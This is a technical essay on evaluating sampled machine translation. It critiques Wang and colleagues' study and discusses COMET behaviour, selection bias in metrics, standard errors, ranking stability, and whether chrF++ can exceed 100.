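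COMET rarely scores an empty line above a real translation of the same source. For English–Chinese, it did so for six of 2,075 translations. But a partly failed run can still look acceptable on average, because an empty Chinese line scores only about 47 points below the system's 86, whereas an overlap metric would give that line zero.

Wang and colleagues' results may contain such a case. Network failures left many of DeepSeek-R1's translations empty. The model scored well below mBART-50, a much smaller translation model, on BLEU (26.77 against 31.41), but slightly above it on COMET (81.05 against 80.81). Zouhar and colleagues advise evaluators to set the scores of empty and wrong-language outputs to 0 before averaging, and to run BLEU or chrF as a check.

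COMET scores also depend on the software version and numerical precision. An old version of Python installs an old version of COMET without warning. For the same English–German translations, the old version gave 0.796 and the new one 0.837. For English–Chinese, the old version gave the higher score, 0.911 compared with 0.862. Running COMET in less precise 8-bit arithmetic to save time raised the average English–Chinese score from 0.842 to 0.881, but the share of system pairs it ranked in the same order as human raters fell from 93% to 61%.

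COMET's scores also depend on the ratings it was trained on. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET after removing the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples, and its average score for the same set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Scores for different language pairs are therefore not comparable, and a score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the exact model. Wang and colleagues, for instance, refer to a 2020 version of COMET in their main text but list the 2022 model in their appendix as the one they used.

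### When a metric grades its own choice

When a system samples many candidates, developers often use a trained metric to choose which one to output. They can use the metric in minimum Bayes risk decoding, or they can re-rank the candidates, for example by keeping the one that COMETKiwi scores highest. If they then report the same metric's score as evidence of quality, that score is biased upwards.

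Suppose the metric gives candidate $i$ the score

$$m_i = q_i + e_i$$

where $q_i$ is the candidate's true quality and $e_i$ the metric's error. The highest score tends to go to a candidate whose error happens to be large and positive. If ten candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner scores 7.7 points above its true quality on average. With 50 candidates, the excess is 11.2 points. The system appears to improve as it draws more samples, although its translations stay exactly as good as before.

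The same bias affects Wang and colleagues' maximum scores. They took the best of ten candidates by each metric, found that it scored well above the greedy output, and concluded that sampling can provide better translations. That may be true, but some of the gain would appear even if every candidate were only as good as the greedy output.

Grading with a different metric helps only to the extent that the two metrics make different mistakes. If their errors in the example have a correlation of 0.6, the second metric still overrates the winner by about 4.6 of the 7.7 points. Trained metrics often share an encoder and much of their training data, so a substantial correlation is likely. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared metric scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overrated translations selected with the same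 metric or with other neural metrics. Selecting translations with several metrics together reduced the problem, and human evaluators favoured the results over those from a single metric.

Kocmi and colleagues warned that their preliminary WMT25 ranking might favour systems that re-rank their outputs or use minimum Bayes risk decoding. Partly to limit this bias, they averaged scores for most languages from two trained metrics that use references, a larger version of COMETKiwi, and two language-model judges. They doubted that this was enough, because trained metrics tend to agree with each other and some teams had used the judges' scoring method to train their systems.

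Their table for Egyptian Arabic shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first overall and scored 0.658 on COMETKiwi, against 0.552 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1, as judge, scored Gemini higher, at 84.5 to 75.0. Tuning towards trained metrics could produce this pattern, but so could a judge's bias towards text from large language models, and the table alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

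### Showing the metric other candidates

COMET scores each candidate as if the others did not exist, whereas human raters often see several translations of the same source and adjust their standards as they go. Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, gave the metric some of that context. Their version encodes one or more alternative translations along with the candidate it is scoring. For each alternative $\mathbf{h}'$, it adds three items to the list that goes into the regression layer:

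$$[\mathbf{h}';\ |\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h}|;\ \mathbf{h}' \odot \mathbf{h}]$$

If most alternative translations say "Monday", comparing them with a candidate that says "Sunday" could identify it as the outlier, even without a reference. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also compares candidates, but it averages the scores by a fixed rule, while COMET-poly learns from human ratings how much weight to give the differences between candidates.

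Züfle and colleagues trained their models from scratch on about 600,000 WMT ratings up to 2023 and tested them on the 2024 ratings for eleven language pairs. The table gives the correlation with human ratings of single segments. The added candidate was the one most similar to the candidate being evaluated.

| Information available to the metric | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
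| Source and output only | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| One other candidate added | 0.160 | 0.281 |
| That candidate's human rating added too | 0.267 | 0.374 |

With three other candidates and no reference, the correlation rose to 0.224, and most of the benefit came from the first two. Randomly chosen candidates also helped, though less than similar ones. A good reference still helped more, as ordinary COMET with a reference reached 0.245. The large gain in the last row requires that people have already rated another translation of the same source, as when a developer tests a new system on an established test set.

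These correlations are low, and they do not show that COMET-poly can pick the best of several candidates. Züfle and colleagues calculated them over all the segments for a language pair, not among candidates for the same source. Other translations could raise such a correlation just by indicating that a source is hard to translate, which would lower the predicted rating of every candidate equally. The alternatives also came from competition data, where different systems produced most of them. Ten samples from one model at a low temperature are likely to be much more alike and to repeat the same mistakes. If all ten contained the mistaken "Sunday", the metric would have no different translation to compare it with.

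## The case for scoring many outputs, and whether rankings hold

Extra references and trained metrics change how evaluators score an output. Other researchers think the larger mistake is collecting only one output per source. In their view, evaluators can keep using BLEU, chrF++ and COMET if the metrics score a fair sample of a system's outputs. In *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues warn that variation in outputs between runs threatens the validity of experimental results.

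### Greedy output as a stand-in for sampled output

Song and colleagues provide the main evidence for this view, though none of it concerns translation. They tested language models on seven benchmarks, using both greedy decoding and 16 to 128 answers per question sampled at a temperature of 1. The table gives four of their results.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy score | Average sampled score | Best run minus worst run |
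|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | Qwen2-7B | 64.4 | 61.7 | 2.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 |

Greedy decoding scored higher on most benchmarks, but sampling usually did better on AlpacaEval 2. Multiple-choice scores differed little between the two methods, which Song and colleagues attribute to the small number of possible answers. The most striking difference was in programming, where Llama-3-8B solved 59% of the tasks with greedy decoding but only 32% with sampling, so the greedy score alone would overstate how well the model does when sampled.

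The order of the models can change too. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but trailed it by 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling. To measure such changes, Song and colleagues used *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If $P$ pairs of models stand in the same order in both rankings, $Q$ pairs stand in opposite orders, and no models tie, then

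$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between the greedy ranking and the ranking by average sampled score ranged from 0.714 on GSM8K to 0.916 on AlpacaEval 2. The GSM8K figure covers seven models, and three of their 21 pairs changed order.

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but it can also change the expected score. Miller (2024) illustrates this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with a model that answers true/false questions, where its chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. When the model samples, it gets 2/3 of them right on average. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so the model gets every question right where its chance was above one half, which is 3/4 of them. The greedy score is therefore about 8 points too high for the sampled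 model. For this reason, Miller advises evaluators never to lower the temperature just to reduce noise.

The same reasoning applies to translation. If users will receive sampled translations, evaluators should score them. But this argument does not show that evaluators need to score more than one sampled translation for each source.

### What the group-level measures capture

Wang and colleagues scored ten candidates per source and summarized them with five group-level measures. In the earlier example with three equally good verbs, suppose six candidates use "postponed", three use "delayed" and one uses "moved". BLEU gives the first six 100 each and the other four 65.8 each.

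| Group-level measure | BLEU | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | the best translation the system can offer |
| Mean | 86.3 | its average performance |
| Minimum | 65.8 | the worst translation a user might get |
| Standard deviation | 16.8 | how consistent the system is |
| Random pick | 100 or 65.8 | what one user gets from one request |

A perfect metric would give all ten the same score, so the standard deviation would be zero. Taking more samples does not help, because BLEU gives "delayed" the same low score every time.

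The expected value of the random pick is the mean, so the two should be almost equal over thousands of sources. In the study's results, they nearly always are.

The maximum score shows what a system could achieve if its best candidate were always chosen. Song and colleagues measured how much that assumption matters on GSM8K, where Llama-3-8B's sampled answers averaged 64.4% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 98.3% when they counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was right, but only to about 85% when reward models chose the answer without access to the solution. Translation has the same difficulty because in ordinary use there is no reference to identify the best candidate.

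The minimum score is useful only if the metric scores the worst candidate lowest. In a group with Outputs A and B, BLEU and chrF++ would score B lower than A, even though A has the wrong day.

Minimums and maximums also shift with the number of candidates. If the scores for one source follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of ten will on average be about 15 points below the mean, and the lowest of fifty about 22 points below, even though the system is the same. A published minimum therefore means little without the number of candidates, and two systems' minimums are comparable only if both systems produced the same number.

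### Measuring variety without a reference

None of these metrics directly measures how much a system varies its wording. Researchers had earlier used BLEU to score candidates against one another, but Wang and colleagues argue that these scores tend towards 0 or 1 when candidates are very similar or very different. They propose the Group Lexical Variance Score (GLVS), which needs no reference.

GLVS puts the words of all $N$ candidates for a source into one pool. If the pool holds $M$ words in total, the frequency of a word $w$ is

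$$f(w) = \frac{\text{count}(w)}{M}$$

Each candidate $c_i$ scores the sum of the frequencies of its distinct words, $W_i$, and the group's score is the mean over the candidates:

$$\text{GLVS}(c_i) = \sum_{w \in W_i} f(w), \qquad \mu_{\text{GLVS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{GLVS}(c_i)$$

The two candidates "the cat sat" and "the cat slept" form a pool of six words. "The" and "cat" each have a frequency of 2/6, and "sat" and "slept" each have a frequency of 1/6. Each candidate scores 2/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so the group also scores 5/6. Two copies of "the cat sat" would score 1, because each candidate would contain every word in the pool. A lower score means more variety. Wang and colleagues multiply the score by 100, so greedy decoding, which has a single output, always gets 100.

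When all candidates have the same length and repeat no words, GLVS is the average share of words that two candidates have in common, counting each candidate's match with itself. In the example, each candidate shares all its words with itself and two thirds with the other, so GLVS is the average of 1 and 2/3, which is 5/6.

GLVS measures only variety, so an evaluator needs another metric to judge whether the variety is good. If the second candidate were "purple seven of", the group would score 1/2, which indicates greater variety even though the output is nonsense. A pair of candidates that differ only in "postponed" and "delayed" scores 0.95, and so does a pair that differ only in "Monday" and "Sunday". Word order has no effect, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score 1 as a pair.

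For English–Chinese at a temperature of 0.5, every system's GLVS was at least 5% below the greedy value, and most were more than 10% below. Mean scores on overlap metrics mostly stayed within 10% of their greedy values, and trained metrics and embedding similarities changed even less. Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling at this temperature varies the wording while largely keeping the meaning, which is plausible for most of the systems.

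One of their examples is less convincing. GLVS showed wide variety in the output of Llama-2-7B-chat that no other metric detected, and they take this as proof that reference-based metrics are insensitive. But this is one of the two chat models whose output probably contains stray English or romanized Chinese. If the stray text changes from one candidate to the next, it lowers GLVS just as switching between good synonyms would.

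### Why averages absorb sampling noise

Scoring one sampled output per source sounds risky, but over a large test set good and bad luck mostly cancel, as with any random error. Suppose the scores of one system's candidates for the same source typically vary by $\sigma = 10$ points. If the evaluator scores one random candidate for each of $n = 2{,}074$ sources, the number of English–Chinese texts from WMT 2023, the standard error of the average is

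$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{2074}} \approx 0.22$$

Repeating the whole experiment would usually give a result within half a point of the first. Using ten candidates per source would reduce the standard error to 0.07, but few comparisons need that precision. With only 100 sources and one candidate each, the standard error would be 1 point.

This calculation treats the test set as fixed. An evaluator who wants to know how a system would do on other texts also has to allow for the luck of which sources are in the set. Miller separates these two kinds of chance. If $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance between sources in their average scores, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ the average variance between candidates for one source, and $K$ the number of candidates, then

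$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}}$$

Scoring more candidates per source reduces only the variance that comes from differences between candidates for the same source. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across sources and 10 points across candidates for the same source. If one candidate per source gives a standard error of 0.49, ten candidates give 0.44, a reduction of only about a tenth. Doubling the number of sources, with one candidate each, lowers it to 0.35. Extra candidates help more when scores vary more between answers to the same question. In an example of Miller's with right-or-wrong answers, a second sample per question removes a third of the variance, though no number of samples can remove more than two thirds.

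A common mistake would be to treat ten candidates for each of 2,074 sources as 20,740 independent results. Candidates for a hard source all tend to score badly, so they provide much less information than the same number of new sources. With the figures above, this mistake would give a standard error of 0.16, about a third of the correct one. To compare two systems, Miller recommends subtracting their scores source by source, because a hard source usually lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels.

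Other studies that repeat whole evaluations have results consistent with this arithmetic. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, almost 90% of the results vary by less than 1 point across three runs per benchmark. The benchmark with the largest variation, a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, has only 100 questions. In *TriggerBench* (2026), a test of whether models remember to carry out an instruction later, the standard deviation was 1.5 to 2.1 points for groups of 100 prompts and 1.0 for all 260.

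Rankings are harder to reproduce, because the difference between systems' scores may be smaller than the noise. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the order of the models stayed the same over five runs. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that rankings were much less stable when comparing prompts to find the best one for a model. With 50 mathematics problems, the prompt that most often ranked first did so in only about 40% of the conditions, and the rankings were still far from stable with 200 problems.

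The arithmetic also assumes that errors on different sources are independent, which evaluators should check. Each GSM8K answer is scored right or wrong, so its standard deviation is at most 50 points. If the answers to the 1,319 problems were independent, the standard deviation of the overall score between runs would be at most 1.4 points. Song and colleagues measured 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B, so something must have shifted many of the answers in a run together, possibly a random seed shared by all the questions. Evaluators could detect this kind of problem by repeating the entire run a few times, but not by calculating a standard error from a single run.

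### Greedy and sampled rankings of 22 systems

Sampling noise is therefore too small to change the order of most translation systems on a test set of this size. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can still change the order if it lowers some systems' scores more than others'. Wang and colleagues ranked their 22 systems by greedy score and again by each group-level measure, using the same metric both times. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The last column shows roughly how many of the 231 pairs of systems changed order, estimated from the tau for the mean.

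| Metric | Mean | Random pick | Minimum | Maximum | Standard deviation | Pairs that changed order (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.09 | 38 |
| chrF++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 32 |
| BERTScore | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 43 |
| COMET | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.71 | 31 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | −0.76 | 27 |

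On the mean, chrF++ and COMET differ by only about one pair in 231. COMETKiwi does slightly better than both, and BERTScore does worse than BLEU. If a good metric were simply one that keeps the greedy ranking under sampling, there would be no reason to prefer COMET to chrF++.

The comparison depends on the COMET figures covering the same 22 systems as the BLEU figures. Their table's caption mentions only five systems, but that must be a mistake. Five systems form ten pairs, so unless some systems tie, tau must be a multiple of 0.2, which rules out reported values such as 0.73 and 0.77. The p-values also rule out five systems, because they round to 0.00, while even perfect agreement among five systems gives a p-value of 0.02 elsewhere in the paper.

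Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy rankings have limited reliability for systems that sample. This is fair for two systems with similar scores, but 81% to 88% of the pairs kept their order under the metrics in the table, so a greedy leaderboard still gives a good idea of which systems are strong and which are weak.

Sampling probably lowers some systems' scores much more than others', which would explain why so many pairs changed order at a temperature as low as 0.5. Only 28 of the 231 pairs have greedy BLEU scores within two points of each other. Even if all 28 changed order, at least ten more pairs with larger gaps must have done so too, and noise of a fraction of a point cannot reverse gaps that large. Wang and colleagues report unusually large score changes for Llama-2-70B-chat and the base version of Llama-2-7B.

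DeepSeek-R1 may have added to the number of pairs that changed order. Wang and colleagues used it through a service that did not let them turn sampling off, so its "greedy" baseline was also sampled. If network failures left fewer of its translations empty in one run than in the other, the model could have moved up or down many places, and a system that climbs ten places changes the order of ten pairs. A ranking without DeepSeek-R1 would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

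The standard deviation column tests whether better systems are more consistent, as Wang and colleagues expected. If they are, the correlation should be strongly negative. It is under COMET and COMETKiwi, but BLEU and chrF++ show no relationship. This could happen if much of the spread in overlap scores came from harmless rewording, as in the example with three verbs, since good and bad systems both reword. But two other overlap metrics, ROUGE and METEOR, gave clearly negative values of −0.56 and −0.47, so the split is not simply between overlap metrics and trained ones. BLEU can also make a very bad system look consistent, because candidates that all score near zero have almost no spread.

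### The Buckets Effect

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the number of candidates affects the rankings, using 10, 20 and 50 candidates per source from five systems at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how many of the ten pairs of systems changed order with 20 candidates and then with 50, apparently compared with the ranking from 10. The counts follow from the study's values for Kendall's tau. With five systems, a tau of 1 means that no pair changed order, 0.8 means one pair, 0.6 means two and 0.4 means three.

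| Group-level measure | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mean | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Random pick | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Maximum | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |

The ranking by minimum score never changed. Wang and colleagues call this the *Buckets Effect*, after the saying that a bucket holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows. They conclude that a system's worst candidate determines its place in the ranking, and that its best candidate is a poor indicator of its overall ability.

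Wang and colleagues' results show that a ranking by the minimum score of ten candidates matches a ranking by the minimum of fifty, but not that the worst candidate determines quality. To show that, they would have needed to find that the minimum agreed better than the mean with human ratings or another independent ranking. They write in an appendix that the minimum matches the "true system ranking", but the study has no such ranking to check this against.

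The minimum is not unusually stable either. Under chrF++, COMET and COMETKiwi, the ranking by mean was exactly as stable. Under ROUGE-1, which matches single words, even the ranking by maximum never changed. Wang and colleagues cite TER, which counts word edits, as further support, because with 20 candidates its best case gave a tau of only 0.4 and its worst case gave 0.8. With 50 candidates, however, both gave 0.8.

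The wide gaps between the five systems' scores can explain this stability. The systems appear to be the ones from the study's temperature experiment: the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the chat version of Qwen3-8B. Those models' greedy BLEU scores run from 15.4 to 44.0, and the closest two differ by 2.0 points. If candidates vary by 10 points, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of about 0.3 with one candidate per source, and less with ten. Rankings of systems this far apart should stay the same when the number of candidates rises from 10 to 50. The one pair whose order reversed under BLEU presumably had closer scores under sampling than under greedy decoding.

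The instability of the maximum has a simple cause too, if weaker systems are also less consistent. For normally distributed scores with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected extremes of a group are

$$\text{minimum} \approx m - k s, \qquad \text{maximum} \approx m + k s$$

where $k$ is 1.54 for ten candidates, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty. Suppose system X has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4, and system Y a mean of 76.5 and a standard deviation of 6.

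| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Minimum of 10 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Minimum of 50 | 71.0 | 63.0 |
| Maximum of 10 | 86.2 | 85.7 |
| Maximum of 50 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

With more candidates, the erratic system Y is more likely to produce an unusually good translation, so its maximum score overtakes X's. It is also more likely to produce a bad one, so its minimum falls further below X's and the ranking by minimum doesn't change. X remains the better choice for a user who receives only one translation, however many candidates are scored. The COMET results fit this explanation well, because the better systems among the 22 had smaller standard deviations in their COMET scores. The BLEU results fit less well, because the standard deviations of the BLEU scores had no relationship with the greedy ranking.

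The worst case can still matter. A hospital that translates discharge instructions may care more about a rare disastrous output than about the average, and Wang and colleagues rightly point out that nobody knows in advance which output it will be. To measure that risk, the share of outputs with a serious error would be more useful than the minimum score, because the minimum depends on how many candidates the evaluator draws.

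### ExpectoSample

Wang and colleagues used these results to develop ExpectoSample, a procedure for choosing metrics and systems. The evaluator starts with several systems and three sample sizes, each at least twice the one before, such as 10, 20 and 50. For each metric, the evaluator ranks the systems by mean score at every size and keeps the metric only if the rankings correlate above a chosen threshold. The evaluator then uses the remaining metrics to rank the systems of interest, with ten or fewer candidates per source. Wang and colleagues name chrF++, COMET and COMETKiwi, but not BLEU, as metrics that give consistent rankings.

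BLEU failed because two neighbouring systems out of five swapped places in its ranking. That swap lowers Spearman's rank correlation, which the procedure suggests using, from 1 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues do not set a threshold for the correlation, so BLEU could be excluded (at 0.95, for example) or kept (at 0.85). METEOR and ROUGE also had perfectly stable mean rankings, so by the same rule they belong on the list.

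The larger problem is that a metric can rank systems consistently and still be invalid. For example, if one model habitually writes longer Chinese sentences than another, a metric that only counts characters will rank the two in the same order with 10, 20 or 50 candidates, and it will pass ExpectoSample. SentTrans would be a realistic test case, because its scores wrongly put the two Llama-2 chat models far ahead of the other systems, and gaps that wide would probably persist with any number of samples. Extra candidates also don't remove any advantage or penalty a system gets from its habitual wording, so a biased metric can look reliable under this procedure.

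Wang and colleagues also suggest that evaluators can filter the metrics on one set of systems and use those that pass on another. But a ranking's stability depends on how far apart the systems are, as well as on the metric. With widely separated systems, even a character count would pass the filter. Some of the 22 systems are much closer, such as the base versions of Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have greedy BLEU scores of 44.19 and 44.00. With a set of systems this close, even an excellent metric might produce different rankings at 10 and 20 candidates.

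The first step of ExpectoSample is more useful as a check on the size of an experiment. If a developer's ranking of systems changes between 10 and 20 candidates, the systems are too close to separate with that test set, and adding sources would help more than adding candidates. To choose between chrF++ and COMET, the evaluator needs people to rate some of the candidates, and can then check which metric's scores better match their ratings.

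## Whether a chrF++ score can exceed 100

A chrF++ score cannot exceed 100, because chrF++ is an F-score on a scale from 0 to 100, where an exact copy of the reference gets 100. Wang and colleagues, who also varied the temperature, report that the score "exceeds 100 at higher temperatures", and they take this as evidence that chrF++ is unreliable for sampled translation. But the values they report above 100 cannot be true chrF++ scores.

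### The temperature experiment

The experiment covered five Llama 2 and Qwen models translating from English into Chinese. Wang and colleagues use the chat version of Qwen3-8B as their main example because, they say, all five follow similar trends. As the temperature rose, Qwen3's GLVS fell, meaning its candidates had fewer words in common. Its COMET and COMETKiwi scores also fell steadily. Wang and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures add variety but preserve less of the meaning, and they therefore call modern translation systems "temperature-constrained". However, Llama-2-7B-chat did slightly better at some temperatures above zero than with greedy decoding.

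BLEU barely changed for the two Llama 2 models while the trained metrics fell, which is a more serious concern than the one Wang and colleagues raise. They criticize BLEU because its score did not reflect the new wording, but a measure of quality should not change when the rewording is harmless.

At the highest temperature, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped translating. The table gives the average length of its output in characters, divided by the length of the source.

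| Temperature | Output length ÷ source length |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 1.50 | 45.6 |

Even the low-temperature figures look too high, because Chinese uses far fewer characters than English. One sample translation in the base models' prompt renders "The weather is beautiful today." in seven Chinese characters, a ratio of 0.23. An average of 0.95 suggests that the chat model was adding stray text even at low temperatures, which fits its very poor TER score under greedy decoding.

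Wang and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about a hacked version of the game Jedi Knight that kept crashing. At a temperature of 1, the model produced a Chinese exclamation about having found a big mistake. At 1.5, it copied the English sentence and then produced fragments of several languages and computer code.

This collapse is hard to reconcile with a flat BLEU score, because almost none of the n-grams in an output dozens of times too long can match the reference. BLEU could have stayed flat up to a temperature of 1.5 only if a few enormous outputs accounted for most of the extra length. Otherwise, the plots must stop at a lower temperature.

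### Why a correct score stops at 100

Take n-grams of one length. Let $h$ be the number in the output, $r$ the number in the reference and $m$ the number that match. Because of clipping, $m$ cannot exceed $h$ or $r$, so precision, $P = m/h$, and recall, $R = m/r$, are both at most 1. If anything matches at all, the F-score formula can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{F_\beta} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{P} + \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{R}$$

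The two weights add up to 1, so $1/F_\beta$ is a weighted average of $1/P$ and $1/R$. The F-score therefore lies between precision and recall and cannot exceed 1. If nothing matches, it is 0.

Programs combine the eight n-gram lengths in different ways. The script *chrF_pp.py* (Popović, 2017) calculates an F-score for each length and averages the eight results. *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page from the translation software company Language Weaver, describes a version that averages the precisions and recalls first, then calculates a single F-score. The two methods can give slightly different scores, but an average of numbers no greater than 1 is also no greater than 1, so both have a maximum of 100 after multiplying by 100.

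The proof holds for any output, whether a good translation or gibberish sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Scoring ten candidates doesn't change the limit either, because if each score is at most 100, so are their mean, minimum and maximum.

Wang and colleagues calculated their scores with a library from Hugging Face (2021). The library's chrF++ function calls sacreBLEU, and Hugging Face's documentation gives the possible range of scores as 0.0 to 100.0, inclusive.

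In Chinese, even a score in the 80s would be surprising. If a program splits the text at spaces, an output that differs from the reference by a single character may have no matching words. The two word n-gram lengths, out of the eight n-gram lengths in chrF++, then add nothing to the score, so it can't exceed 75 unless the evaluator splits the text into words first.

### A percentage of the greedy score

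Under greedy decoding, Qwen3's chrF++ score was 34.91. Qwen2.5-72B scored highest of the 22 systems, at 40.36. To get a true score of 100, Qwen3 would have had to reproduce every reference exactly, at temperatures where its COMET and COMETKiwi scores fall.

The plot probably shows each score as a percentage of the greedy score. On that scale, greedy decoding is at 100 for every metric, and a chrF++ score of 35.3 would appear as 101. The scale would also make it easy to draw GLVS, which starts at 100, on the same axes as BLEU and chrF++, which start at about 42 and 35.

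This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues do not explain the scale in the text or the caption. The best evidence for it is that they label an axis "% vs. greedy baseline" in plots elsewhere that compare sampling with greedy decoding.

Those other plots are only a partial precedent, though, because they show the percentage *change* from the greedy score, so an unchanged score is at 0, not 100. If the temperature plot used that scale, a value above 100 would mean that Qwen3's chrF++ score had more than doubled, to over 69.8, which is hardly more believable than a true score of 100. In the preprint's image files, Wang and colleagues put "delta" in the names of the plots that show changes, but not in the name of the temperature plot. This fits a plot of percentages with greedy decoding at 100 and a plot of ordinary scores equally well.

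The GLVS curve doesn't help to decide between ordinary scores and percentages, because it would look the same either way.

### How a longer output can gain

If the scores are percentages of the greedy value, chrF++ must rise above its greedy value while the trained metrics fall. This can happen because chrF++ gives recall more weight than precision. The table compares a longer output with a shorter one, using n-grams of a single length, of which the reference has 100.

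| | Shorter output | Longer output |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams in the output | 75 | 120 |
| Matches | 30 | 36 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| F-score with β = 2 | 31.6 | 34.6 |
| F-score with β = 1 | 34.3 | 32.7 |

With the standard β of 2, the longer output's score is 109.6% of the shorter one's, although a smaller share of its text matches the reference. If the shorter output were the greedy one, a plot of scores as percentages of the greedy score would show the longer output at 109.6. With a β of 1, which weights precision and recall equally, the longer output's score would fall to 95.5% of the shorter one's.

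Putting $P = m/h$ and $R = m/r$ into the formula shows how much extra text has to match before it pays off:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{\beta^2 r + h}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{5m}{4r + h}$$

Adding text increases both $m$ and $h$. The score rises when the share of added n-grams that match exceeds $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, where $F_\beta$ is the score before the addition. In the example, 6 of the 45 added n-grams (13.3%) match. The threshold is 6.3% for a β of 2 and 17.1% for a β of 1, so the addition raises the score with a β of 2 and lowers it with a β of 1.

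At Qwen3's greedy score, the threshold is about 7%. This is only a rough guide because chrF++ combines eight n-gram lengths. Common Chinese characters could easily match that often by chance, but six-character sequences rarely would.

A longer output sometimes deserves a higher score, such as when a sampled translation includes a clause that the greedy one leaves out. But chrF++ gives the same credit to a rambling output that happens to contain more of the reference's characters.

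Clipping limits how far this can go. An output $k$ times as long as the reference, with $k$ at least 1, has a precision of at most $1/k$, so with a β of 2

$$\text{score} \leq \frac{500}{4 + k}$$

An output twice as long as the reference can score up to 83, but one ten times as long can score at most 36. If the reference has about a quarter as many characters as the source, an output of Llama-2-7B-chat's average length at 1.5 is roughly 200 times as long as the reference and can score at most about 2.5. Very long outputs therefore push chrF++ towards zero, and only moderate lengthening could have raised Qwen3's score. Wang and colleagues give output lengths for Llama-2-7B-chat but not for Qwen3, so the paper doesn't show whether Qwen3's outputs grew only moderately.

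Greater variety alone could also raise chrF++ above the greedy score if the plot shows the best of several candidates instead of their mean. But variety should then raise the best COMET score too, at least at low temperatures, and Qwen3's COMET score fell throughout.

### Software faults and measures without a limit

If the plot does show ordinary chrF++ scores, something went wrong in the calculation. Missing clipping would best fit the reported pattern. Suppose an output consists of the word "the" thirty times and the ten-word reference contains it twice. Counting single words only, clipping limits the matches to 2, which gives a score of 14.3. Without clipping, all thirty words match, recall is 30/10, and the score is 214. Rambling, repetitive output becomes more likely at high temperatures, so this error could push scores above 100 there while low-temperature scores still look normal.

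However, common scoring programs do clip n-gram counts. Popović's script takes the smaller of the two counts for every n-gram. NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, does the same by intersecting the two sets of counts. Wang and colleagues would have needed code other than the library they name to produce the temperature plot.

Scaling a score twice is an easier mistake to make. NLTK returns chrF as a fraction between 0 and 1, while Hugging Face multiplies it by 100. A researcher who switches from NLTK to Hugging Face and keeps multiplying by 100 would turn 34.91 into 3,491. But this mistake would also push the greedy and low-temperature scores far above 100, and Wang and colleagues report values above 100 only at higher temperatures.

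Rounding errors can also push a score slightly above 100. coderapp's *Compute corpus-level BLEU score for translations in Python via SacreBLEU*, a copy of a programming question, gives the BLEU score for an exact match as 100.0000004. Hugging Face's documentation uses the same example and rounds the result to 100.0. The excess is far too small to see on a plot, and it arises only when the output is almost identical to the reference.

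Some metrics can exceed 100. TER divides the number of word edits by the length of the reference, and the number of edits has no upper limit. Hugging Face explains that a TER above 100 means there are more edits than words in the reference. Llama-2-70B-chat's TER of 2,169 is therefore possible, and means about 22 edits for every reference word.

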